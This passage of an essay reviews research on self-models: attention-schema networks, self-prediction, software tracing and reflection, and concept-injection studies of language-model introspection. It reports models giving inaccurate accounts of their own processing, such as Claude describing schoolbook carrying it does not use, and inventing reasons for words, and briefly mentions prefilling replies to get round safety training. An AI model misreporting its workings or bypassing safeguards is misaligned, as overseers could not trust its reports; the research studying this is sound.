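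In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) designed a coarse schema for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer calculates attention scores, which determine how much each part of the input affects the processing of the others. ASAC adds a module that matches these scores to a limited set of learned patterns, reconstructs the scores from those patterns, and adds the result to the original scores.

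Saxena and colleagues found that the module made image classification more accurate, sped up learning, and helped with noisy and unfamiliar images. The improvement with noisy images would be expected from Dołęga and Dewhurst's argument, because replacing exact scores with standard patterns removes small, random variations. But the network also keeps the original scores, so the coarse version only supplements the detailed one. A better test of coarseness would compare a module that has few patterns with one that has many, after removing the original scores from both.

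### Judging and cooperating with others

Graziano's theory also predicts that an agent with a model of its own attention will be better at dealing with other agents. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of connecting a network's attention to a control module. In the version closest to the theory, the module learned to predict the network's own attention and could switch parts of it off. Teams of these networks played cooperative games, including one where they had to avoid wandering ghosts. This version did best across ten training runs, but Liu and colleagues call its advantage "marginal" and their results preliminary.

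Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a similar design to test separately whether a self-model makes a network better at understanding others and whether it makes the network easier for others to understand. They recorded the attention scores of one network, the sender, as it classified pictures, and scrambled half of the recordings. A second network, the receiver, then learned to tell real recordings from scrambled ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

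| | Receiver has a schema | Receiver has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender has no schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

On average, giving the receiver a schema improved accuracy by 6 percentage points, while giving the sender one improved it by 22. The schema therefore mainly made a network easier to read. It did not significantly change how well the networks classified pictures, which suggests that they had not simply become more capable generally.

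In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured in a picture. They earned points for each new pixel they coloured, and lost out when both chose the same pixel on the same turn. On average, pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, while its partner remained cautious. Farrell and colleagues infer that the network with the schema had become predictable enough for its partner to avoid the pixels it chose.

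The sender's large effect may have another explanation. Networks with a schema could also set some of their attention scores to zero, and the recordings included these zeros. Scrambling may be easier to spot in a pattern with many zeros, regardless of whether the network can predict its own attention. Testing this would require a sender that can set attention scores to zero but has not learned to predict its attention.

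If the effect is due to self-prediction, it supports a point close to Dennett's, that self-models may be simple partly because other agents need to understand us. But the networks' partners learned from their attention scores or choices, not from self-descriptions, so a self-model might make an agent easier to understand even if the agent never reports on itself. Farrell and colleagues point out that this could be a disadvantage in a competition, because an opponent could also understand the agent more easily.

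### When a network simplifies itself

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, suggest why self-prediction might make a network easier to read. They trained networks to classify pictures or text and, at the same time, to predict the activations in one or more of their own inner layers. Training minimised the following quantity:

*L* = *w*<sub>c</sub>*L*<sub>c</sub> + (*w*<sub>s</sub>/*n*)(*â* − *a*)²

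Here *L*<sub>c</sub> is the classification error, *a* is the list of *n* activations, and *â* is the network's prediction of them. The last part of the formula adds up the squared errors in these predictions and divides by *n*. The weights *w*<sub>c</sub> and *w*<sub>s</sub> determine how much classification and self-prediction each matter.

The network can reduce its self-prediction error by making better predictions or by making its activations easier to predict. Suppose a unit's activation is 3 for half of the inputs and 7 for the rest, and the network always predicts 5. The squared error is 4. If training changes the activations to 4.5 and 5.5, the same prediction has a squared error of only 0.25, so the network's self-knowledge has improved because its activations moved closer to what it predicts.

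To see whether this happened, Premakumar and colleagues measured complexity in two ways. The first was the spread of the weights in the final layer, since a narrower spread means that more weights are close to zero and have little effect. The second was an estimate of the *real log canonical threshold*, which is roughly the number of parameters that affect the trained network's performance. Before both measurements, they removed the outputs that predicted activations, so that they compared networks of the same size.

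| Task | Network | Weight on self-prediction | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | One inner layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | 1 to 50 | Very small, except in some small networks |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories (CIFAR-10) | ResNet18, a much deeper network | 0.5 to 2 | No improvement |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) | A small text network | 100 or 500 | Slight improvement |

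Self-prediction reduced both measures of complexity on all three tasks. The estimated number of effective parameters generally fell further when self-prediction counted for more in training. The spread of the network's weights usually did too, though not consistently for the photographs.

The exceptions were the digit networks with only 64 or 128 inner units. When the weight on self-prediction was 20 or 50, they failed to learn to recognise digits properly, and the estimates of their effective parameters became meaningless. Premakumar and colleagues think the extra task interfered with the main one. A network could predict itself perfectly by keeping each unit's activation the same for every picture, but it could not then tell a 3 from an 8.

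These results complicate the idea that self-modelling only uses up resources. The calculation for the delivery robot determined which parts of its machinery were worth tracking, assuming that the machinery was fixed. If training can also change the machinery, an agent could become simple enough to model itself in more detail without using a lot of resources. The digit networks learned to predict every unit in their inner layer, which is much closer to an implementation detail than the location of a spotlight, and the larger networks lost very little accuracy.

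Self-prediction still took resources. A digit network with 512 inner units needs 5,120 weights in its final layer to choose among ten digits. Predicting its inner layer takes another 262,144, which increases the network's total by about 64%. The task was also unusually easy in one respect, because the final layer received its input directly from the layer it was predicting and could in principle have copied each activation without simplifying anything. An agent that had to predict distant parts of itself, or its own future activity, might need far more machinery.

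Premakumar and colleagues measured the fall in complexity after removing the outputs that predicted the activations, so the networks stayed simpler without the self-model. An engineer could use self-prediction during training, then discard it and keep the benefit in a system with no knowledge of its own activations. Natural selection could produce the same result only if self-prediction were useful during an animal's development and stopped afterwards. Engineers may also have easier ways to simplify a network, such as penalising large weights. Premakumar and colleagues compared their networks only with ones that had no self-prediction, so it is unclear whether self-prediction is worth its extra resources when simplicity is the only aim.

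## Computer systems that record their own running

Commercial software offers better figures on the resources self-monitoring takes than brains or neural networks do. Engineers routinely make software record what it is doing, and they measure how much this slows it down because users notice delays. Nobody has measured what it would take for a brain to monitor itself in more detail, and the networks that tracked their own attention were small.

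The records come in three main kinds. A *log* is a list of events that a program writes down as they happen, such as "payment failed at 14:02". A *trace* follows one request, such as a web search, through every program that helps answer it. A *profile* shows where a program spends its time. Some profilers, the tools that produce profiles, add measuring code to the program. Others interrupt it at regular intervals and record which function is running. If one function is running in 300 of 1,000 samples, the profiler estimates that it takes 30% of the time.

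### What a trace costs at Google

A single web search at Google can involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who sees that searches are slow may have no idea which machine is responsible. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built to find out. Dapper gives a request an identifying number that travels with every message the request sets off. For each piece of work, or *span*, it records the name, the start and finish times, and the span that caused it. Dapper can then use these records to rebuild the whole request as a tree, with, for example, the spelling check on one branch and the image search on another.

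A span takes up 426 bytes on average. It leaves out the contents of the messages, for privacy, and what the processors did in between. So even a trace of every request would be coarse. Sigelman and colleagues measured what it would do to a web search cluster:

| Requests traced | Change in average response time | Change in requests handled per second |
|---|---|---|
| All | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.40% | −0.73% |
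| 1 in 4 | +6.38% | −0.30% |
| 1 in 8 | +4.12% | −0.23% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.12% | −0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.20% | −0.06% |

The response time measurements have an error of 2.5%, so the last two rows show no detectable delay. Dapper's first working version traced one request in 1,024. Storage was another reason to keep so few traces, since even the sample came to more than a terabyte a day and engineers wanted it kept for two weeks.

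A tiny sample is enough for a busy service. Suppose a fault affects one request in 10,000. A service that handles 10,000 requests a second produces 86,400 faulty ones a day, and Dapper records about 84 of them. But a service that handles ten requests a second produces only 86 a day, and Dapper records one about every twelve days. Google therefore began to replace the fixed sampling rate with one that rises when traffic is low, when extra tracing does little harm.

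The engineers applied something like the delivery robot's rule to their own records. They had built one index for finding traces by service and another for finding them by machine. An index needs about three-quarters as much storage as the traces, and too few people searched by machine to justify a separate index, so the team merged the two.

### A summary of every request

Sampling works badly when someone needs the trace of one particular request. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mint*, studied tracing at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, where one large shopping system generates about 20 pebibytes of traces a day (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes). Alibaba kept only a sample, and over 30 days, 27% of the traces its analysts asked for were missing. Nobody could have known which traces to keep, because the analysts often decided what they needed days after the requests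 had finished.

Huang and colleagues' system, Mint, relies on most requests being similar. In one service, the traces of about 147,000 requests followed eight patterns. Mint stores each pattern once and records which requests followed it. It keeps specific values, such as customer numbers and exact timings, only for unusual requests, meaning those that have an extreme value or took a rare path. An analyst who looks up an ordinary request gets an outline with the values blanked out.

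Mint cut storage to 2.7% of what complete traces would need. In tests on one of Alibaba's working systems, with full detail for 10% of requests, it raised processor use by 0.86% and response times by 0.21%. Huang and colleagues also introduced 56 faults into two test systems and gave each tracing method the same amount of storage. Standard diagnostic programs correctly identified the cause about 25% of the time from ordinary samples and 50% of the time from Mint's records.

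This is good evidence that summaries are useful, and some of the clearest support for the claim that details seldom help. *An Online Probabilistic Distributed Tracing System* (2024) likewise lists a large amount of extraneous measurement among the things that limit tracing in practice. But Alibaba's missing traces complicate the claim, because it can be hard to tell in advance which details will be useless, even if most are.

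### When measuring changes the program

Recording what a program does takes processor time and memory from the program, so it can change what the program does. Engineers call this the *probe effect*. *Kernels and Tracing* (Watson, 2021) demonstrates it using DTrace, a tool that attaches measuring code to a running operating system, and a test program that copies ten megabytes of zeros and discards them.

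| What DTrace recorded | Average running time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21 seconds | |
| Number of memory allocations | 0.21 seconds | None detectable |
| Number of lock operations | 0.43 seconds | 109% |
| Number of lock operations by the copying program only | 0.56 seconds | 168% |
| Lock operations, with the chain of function calls behind each | 1.46 seconds | 602% |

A lock stops two parts of a system from changing the same data at once. The copying involved six memory allocations and about 170,000 lock operations. Each count took only about 1.3 millionths of a second, but these delays added up. Tracing one program instead of all of them slowed the copying further, presumably because DTrace had to check a name every time.

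Watson chose this program to show a large effect, and the effect would be smaller in most software. Still, the test suggests why tracking implementation details takes a lot of resources. There are many of them, and they change far more often than the summaries do, so whatever monitors them has to keep pace with those changes.

The probe effect can distort a record as well as slow a program down. When two parts of a program use the same data, a small delay can change which of them uses it first. A fault that depends on this order may therefore disappear when someone tries to record it. Wegner similarly worried that thinking about a mental operation interferes with carrying it out.

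Even light monitoring can give wrong answers. *Don't Blindly Trust Your Profiler* (Marr, 2023) reports that profilers for the programming language Java slow programs by only 1% to 5.4% on average, but don't reliably identify the same five functions as taking the most time. One reason, mentioned in *Divining Profiler Accuracy* (Burchell and Marr, 2025), is that some profilers can examine a program only at points where it is safe to pause, so they attribute running time to the wrong code. To find out which profilers were right, the researchers slowed down chosen pieces of code and checked whether the profilers detected the change. *Can We Know Whether a Profiler is Accurate* (Marr, 2025) reports that the profilers differed widely in accuracy.

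### What a compiler throws away

The profilers made other mistakes because they lacked the information linking the running program to its *source code*, the code its programmers wrote. Source code has named variables and numbered lines. A compiler translates it into instructions for the processor, and an optimising compiler also rearranges the program to make it faster. If the source code adds up the numbers from 1 to 10 in a loop, the compiler may insert the answer, 55, so the finished program has no loop and no running total. The compiler may also copy a short function into every place that uses it, so that the function no longer exists as a separate piece of code.

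Compilers can save a table, known as *debug information*, that links a program's machine instructions to the lines and variables in its source code. The processor doesn't need this table, and companies often leave it out of the software they sell. Even when the table is included, it can have gaps, and a debugger may display "optimized out" in place of a variable's value.

Design pressure is unusually easy to see in compilers, which must preserve a program's results but discard whatever only helps people follow how the program reached them. A program that examined its own instructions would not find the names and steps its programmers had in mind, though programmers can ask for a slower version that keeps them. Brains have no source code, so the comparison with them is limited.

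### Programs that use a description of themselves

A program usually runs the same way whether or not anyone reads its log. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith designed a programming language in which a program could inspect and alter a description of itself and thereby change what it did. Computer scientists call this *reflection*. Smith (1982) presents the language, a version of the much older Lisp called 3-Lisp, in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*.

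A program called an interpreter carries out a Lisp program step by step. It tracks the value of each variable and what remains to be done, and ordinary programs can't see most of this. In 3-Lisp, a program can access both as ordinary data. Smith (1984) gives short examples in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*. One procedure searches the list of variables to check whether a name has a value yet. Another discards the description of what remains to be done, which ends the program.

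That only works if the description stays linked to the running program in both directions. Smith compares it to capsizing a canoe and swimming ashore to work out what went wrong. You need to know what you were doing when you capsized, and a general description of yourself won't include that. Your conclusions must also change how you paddle. Pattie Maes called this link a *causal connection* in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987). Her example is a program that steers a robot's arm using a stored position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves.

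3-Lisp secures the link between the interpreter and its description of itself by making that description the program that runs everything else. The description therefore can't differ from what the interpreter does. But something has to run the description too. Smith uses another copy of the interpreter, and another to run that one, in an endless tower.

This looks like the regress described by Metzinger and by Brcic and Yampolskiy, but Smith found a way to build it on a finite machine. An unused level has no state of its own to store, so the machine only has to create the levels that a program uses. But no program can inspect all of itself at once. When a 3-Lisp program inspects itself, it can see its state from a moment earlier, but not the new level that is running the inspection. Smith accepts that a finite mechanism can't make everything about itself explicit.

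In practice, a description that also runs the system has to be both easy to reason about and fast, and Maes points out that these aims often conflict. The alternative is a separate description, which might specify only that a task must finish within a certain time. The interpreter then has to find a way to meet that requirement, and in 1987 Maes considered it an open question how far this could work.

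Reflection also makes it harder for a compiler to optimize a program. If the program might read any variable at any moment, the compiler can't safely discard one. *Flexible Non-intrusive Dynamic Instrumentation for WebAssembly* (2024) describes a system that runs WebAssembly, a compact code format used by web browsers, and lets engineers attach small pieces of measuring code to a running program. If the added code only counts how often something happens, the compiler reduces it to a single addition. But if the added code might read or change the program's state, the system has to bring that state up to date before each call to the added code.

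Most languages let a program inspect only part of how it runs. A Java program can list the functions that belong to an object, and a Python program can also examine its own chain of unfinished function calls, but neither can normally inspect how the processor is storing its numbers. Smith writes that the designer of a reflective language chooses what to make explicit and what to "absorb". Maes found the object-oriented languages of the time needlessly limited, because each offered a fixed set of facilities and adding one meant changing the interpreter.

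The delivery robot's calculation included the resources used by the alarm and by each look-up, but not any used to keep look-ups possible. The system has to be built to allow them, which can use resources even if the agent never looks anything up.

### Paying for the full record

In some cases people record a lot of detail and hope never to need it. An airliner's flight recorder stores measurements such as altitude, engine speed and the position of the controls for at least the last 25 hours of flight, overwriting the oldest data. The aircraft doesn't use the recording to fly. Investigators need it after a crash, when they can no longer take those measurements or repeat the flight. If one failure in millions of flights is terrible enough, the recording is worth making even though almost all of it is erased unread.

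Programmers have a similar problem with faults that appear once and then don't recur. *Record-and-replay* tools let them replay the same failure as often as they like. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes one such tool, rr, which began at Mozilla. A processor given the same instructions and inputs will nearly always do the same thing, so rr records what comes in from outside the program, such as the contents of files and the timing of interruptions, rather than the program's internal states. It later runs the program again with those inputs, which recreates the contents of the program's memory at every step.

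The recording can be small. One test ran a set of JavaScript programs for about 33 seconds and normally used about 420 megabytes of memory at its peak. Apart from copies of the program's own files, rr needed only about 2.6 megabytes to recreate the run. The bigger drawback was speed, since recording made four of the five test programs 1.5 to 1.8 times slower. The fifth, which builds a large piece of software using many processes at once, took nearly eight times as long, partly because rr lets only one thread of work run at a time.

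Other tools do better, at least on some programs. *iReplayer* (2018) reports an average slowdown of 3%. The tool can replay a failure inside the process where it happened, so software can diagnose the cause there. In *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems* (2003), Sundmark, Thane and colleagues tried replay techniques on an industrial robot's controller and a military aircraft's radar, and found the extra load acceptable in both.

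Replay complicates the argument from limited resources, which tends to assume that recording more detail takes more storage. A system that can rerun itself can recover almost every detail of an earlier run while storing very little. But the system must behave the same way each time it gets the same inputs, and there must be time to run it again. A brain isn't predictable in this sense, and it can't go through an earlier period again with the same inputs.

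### Records that the system never uses

Detailed self-monitoring is more practical for software than for brains because engineers can switch it on when they need it. DTrace has little effect on a system while nobody is using it, and Google can turn Dapper off altogether. A person can turn her attention to her breathing, but she can't add a pathway to her visual cortex to investigate a problem and then remove it. An animal would have to grow such a pathway and keep it alive for years, which makes rarely useful detail much less worthwhile.

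Software can also store detail for someone else to use. At Google, about 200 engineers consulted Dapper on a typical weekday, and one team estimated that what they learned from it had made their service respond about a hundred times faster. Only the engineers understood why the service got faster. Natural selection has no obvious counterpart to these engineers, so it could hardly favour a detailed neural record that the animal itself couldn't use.

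Such a record may not be self-knowledge at all. Most traces and logs, however detailed, are no more part of a self-model than the delivery robot's unused log was. They also fail Smith's requirement that a self-description must matter to the system. When describing Google as a company, it may be reasonable to treat its engineers and machines as a single system that does use the traces, but the same reasoning would make a patient and her neurologist one person with detailed self-knowledge.

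Some software uses its own records. A *just-in-time compiler* translates a program as it runs, and can use a profile of the run so far to decide which parts to optimise. *Sampling Optimized Code for Type Feedback* (2020) describes several systems that do this continuously, including one that takes samples to detect changes in a program's behaviour. In a simpler example, Dapper adjusts its sampling rate using a measurement of the service's own traffic. In both cases the system acts on a summary, such as a count or a rate, while the detailed records go to people.

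A program could also read its own log files. It could then look up a great deal of detail about itself on demand, and might put that detail to good use. But an engineer with the same files could learn the same things, so the program would gain theoretical self-knowledge, unless it could also detect its states without the files.

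## Language models that were never trained to introspect

A chatbot doesn't normally have a log of its own activations to read, so anything it knows about its current workings has to come from inside the network. Developers train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Neither stage normally rewards an accurate account of what is happening inside the model.

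The model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and one trip through the stack is called a *forward pass*. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and then artificial neurons process each list separately. The numbers at every stage are called the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to calculate how likely each possible next token is. It chooses one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

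### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it uses two routes at the same time. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

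When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers traced the calculation in this conversation too and found the same two routes as before. The model's explanation is distorted because it includes a step that the traced calculation doesn't contain.

The tracing method replaces the model's neurons with a larger set of artificial "features" that are easier to interpret. It gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, so it could have missed some carrying. But they also tested the last-digit route in the original model. The same lookup helps the model complete citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 came out in 1995. When they replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the model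 changed the year to 1998.

The activations from the calculation are still available when the model explains itself, because later tokens can draw on them through attention. But the model apparently has nothing like Dennett's print-out routine to turn them into words.

The same model does keep track of whether it recognises a name, which is a simpler task. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the model declines to answer by default, and that a well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, suppresses this refusal. When asked which sport the unknown "Michael Batkin" plays, the model responds that it can't tell. This recognition is a coarse summary, much like the quiz player's confidence, and it can be wrong. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, it may make up an answer.

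### Injecting a concept

A language model's plausible report about itself is poor evidence of introspection, because the model could be imitating the many descriptions people give of their own minds in its training text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gets around this problem by changing a model's activations directly and checking whether its reports change with them.

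To inject the concept of bread, for example, Lindsey records the model's activations when someone asks it to talk about bread, and subtracts its average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents bread. In a new conversation, he tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, adds these numbers to its activations at one layer, and asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The model succeeds only if it gives a coherent answer, names the right concept, and, before mentioning the word, says that it has noticed something.

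Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The public versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though a true rate of up to about 3% is consistent with that result. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

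This ability is patchy. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model responded that it detected no injected thought, then added that the ocean was calm. Stronger injections could make it talk about nothing but the concept, or produce nonsense. Even when the model succeeded, it often added details that nobody could check, such as that the thought felt unusually intense.

Another experiment tested whether a model can recognise words it didn't choose, which it might do in ordinary use. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Usually it said the word was an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say that it had meant it, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the concept afterwards didn't do this. The model therefore seems to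 decide whether a word was its own by checking what it had been about to say. This could be useful, because people sometimes write part of a model's reply themselves to get round its safety training.

Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so the 20% figure may not apply to newer models. Outside researchers can't alter Claude's activations, so they have mostly repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download.

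### What the models notice

A model could detect an injected concept without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent responses and Llama in 32%, but neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

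A model that had partly identified the concept should make related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it, whether or not the model has identified it, and this may explain many of the correct answers. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen named the right concept much less often. They compare the models to the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, and suggest that the models do detect something odd but then make up what it was.

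Some of the "detections" may not be real either. At one setting that worked well, injections also led Qwen to say that it felt as though it had hands (29% of the time) and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16%), though it reported injected thoughts more often than either. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as that it had received one itself, so its reports there are not evidence of introspection.

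Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in another open model, Gemma 3 27B. They found "gate" features that push the model towards answering "no", and "evidence carrier" features that respond to many different injections and switch the gates off. Together, these features resemble the delivery robot's alarm, which indicates that something is wrong but not what. The model names the concept using largely separate machinery in later layers.

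Singh and colleagues question whether models that report an injection are detecting a change in their internal state. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with an injection is also an unusual trial, so a model could do well by noticing anything odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often described these as injections too. When "the text was manipulated" was added as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance and tended to choose "injection", while Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened.

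This is a serious objection to the claim that models can tell when someone has interfered with their activations, but a weaker one to the claim that they have coarse self-knowledge. The strange prompt also changes a model's activations, and Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine self-monitor might not know what caused the state it detects. A person can know she is thirsty without knowing whether the cause is salty food or hot weather.

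In the newest study, *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a harder question. They showed each model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word or "none". The text was identical either way, so it couldn't help the models answer. Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time.

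| Model | Correct word when there was an injection | Correct "none" when there was not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages are somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues used only concepts that each model had located well in earlier trials. The results also depended on the labels. When the labels were digits in a random order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials. But random changes of the same size as the injections gave results below chance, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the change.

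Zou and colleagues traced the answers to a few *attention heads*, the units that carry information from one token to another. One group of 32 heads affected whether the model reported an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which word it chose. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different word, the models usually named that word instead, though less reliably in Gemma.

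Small models can therefore report that a change happened and roughly where. Zou and colleagues count this as introspection because the report depends on an internal change and isn't just the injected concept appearing in the answer. It also meets the broader definitions, but not Singh and colleagues' stricter standard, because a simple threshold on some internal quantity could produce the same answers.

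### Do models know themselves better than others do?

An injection leaves the text unchanged, so an outsider who saw only the text couldn't detect it. But an outsider might answer questions about a model's ordinary behaviour as well as the model itself. An early study, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second letter. Without special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer.

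Li Ji-An and colleagues reported more success in 2025. They showed a model a series of sentences, each with a label calculated from the model's own activations as it read that sentence, and it often labeled new sentences correctly. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well or better using only the numbers that represent the words before the model's first layer. The labels reflected properties of the sentences, so the model could get them right without introspecting. When Singh and colleagues derived labels from the activations in a way that broke the connection with the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label.

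A model may predict itself better than other models can without having privileged access. A woman may predict her sister's choices better than a stranger would because the two think alike, and a model is more like itself than any other model is. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) accounted for this similarity in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They measured which of two sentences a model found more probable, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and then asked it which was better English. If the model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model. The 21 models tested included some that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

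Song and colleagues found no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting the next word. One model's answers matched another's probabilities more closely when the two models were more similar, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than that similarity would predict. The models usually picked the grammatical sentence, so confusion about the questions doesn't explain the result. They seem to use different knowledge to answer questions about grammar than to produce sentences.

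In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Their tasks included predicting a particular word of a future answer and working out which of several similar questions had led to a given answer. On average, models did better on their own answers than other models did on the same answers. If there were no real advantage, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But Naphade and colleagues didn't allow for similarity between models. In one task, a model writes clues to a secret word and a fresh copy guesses it. The copy would have an advantage just from making the same associations.

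Their most interesting result concerns GPT-5.2. They asked it to predict, without reasoning step by step, what it would choose in a moral dilemma after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemma were. To find out why, they examined Qwen3-32B. Asking it for a prediction made it spread its attention more widely over the text, which they suggest leads it to analyze the dilemma more broadly. If so, the model may predict its choice by thinking harder about the dilemma, without examining itself.

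Song and colleagues' test is stricter, so the case for privileged access in ordinary tasks is still weak. But they tested older models, and only on language, which leaves open whether newer models have privileged access to their choices. Repeating Naphade and colleagues' tasks with near-twin models would help settle this.

### Capacity and training

The argument from limited resources has to change before it can explain these gaps. Extra signals in a brain use extra energy, but a standard language model's forward pass through a given text takes the same number of multiplications whether the activations represent the city of Dallas or the model's own uncertainty. The model also normally stores information about earlier tokens for later ones to use. A more detailed self-representation therefore needn't use more energy or storage, unless the model also writes a longer answer.

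A model has a fixed number of neurons. Lindsey and colleagues explain that it is thought to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Machinery for tracking the model's own workings could take up space that would otherwise help it predict text.

A complete record of a model's own processing would not fit. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and has 32 layers, so the layers' outputs for a single token total 131,072 numbers. Copying them all would fill the lists of 32 later tokens. But one sentence is enough to describe the two routes Claude uses for addition, so lack of space is a poor explanation for its mistake about how it adds.

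Macar and colleagues' results also suggest that capacity isn't the main limit on detecting injections. They tested versions of one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at different stages of training, all with the same number of neurons. The early versions couldn't tell trials with an injection from trials without one. After *direct preference optimisation*, in which developers train a model to favour the better of two answers, false alarms fell almost to zero, while the model still detected some injections. Training it only to imitate the better answers didn't have this effect.

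Training can also hide what a model detects. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts when developers teach them to refuse some requests. After they removed the part of Gemma's activations most closely linked to refusal, it detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, though false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Training a single added vector raised detection by 75 percentage points, and such a small addition probably could not have helped if the model had lacked capacity.

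The rewards in training explain the pattern better. Knowing how it adds 36 and 59 doesn't help a model predict text or please its users, so by the delivery robot's rule, that knowledge isn't worth even a tiny amount of capacity. But developers train models not to make up facts, which rewards models for tracking whether they recognise a name. Detecting injections is harder to explain this way. Lindsey points out that models never encounter injections in training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose.

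Some self-knowledge may also be a by-product. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to certain questions with arbitrary words. Without further training, it became better at predicting the first or second word of its answers. This may require little introspection, at least for the first word, because the model can predict it correctly just by starting its answer as usual.

These models fit a weaker version of the argument, in which they have coarse self-knowledge mainly where training rewards it. It is less clear that scarcity plays any part, because training might fail to build self-knowledge it doesn't reward even in a model with plenty of spare capacity. The full argument also requires training to remove self-knowledge that isn't useful enough to justify the capacity it takes up, and none of these experiments shows this happening.

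### Repeating what people say about themselves

Limited capacity and missing rewards could explain why Claude doesn't know how it adds, but not why it says it carried the 1 instead of saying that it doesn't know. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people have written, but has to develop its own method for doing it. Training to predict text would then encourage the false explanation, because people often write about carrying the 1 and rarely about combining a rough estimate with a table of last digits.

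The people who judged the job applicant also seem to have relied on conventional explanations. The models' tendency to answer "apple" may come from text too. When Lederman and Mahowald prompted Qwen to name a word, with no injection, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. But Llama almost never produced "apple" given the same prompt, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Learned ways of talking could also hide self-knowledge that a model does have. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which models denied an injection had occurred. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers reversed this. Claude's schoolbook explanation of addition may also hide some usable knowledge of the two routes it uses, though there is no evidence of this yet.

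Imitation and limited resources are compatible explanations, since a model without detailed self-knowledge has to base its account of itself on something else. To distinguish their effects, researchers could train small and large models to add, using text in which every explanation of addition describes an invented method, such as counting up from the larger number. They would then find the routes each model uses and disturb one at random while the model works on a sum. They would reward half of the models for identifying the disturbed route. Those models would need privileged access to their own workings, because the text of the sum would not show which route was disturbed.

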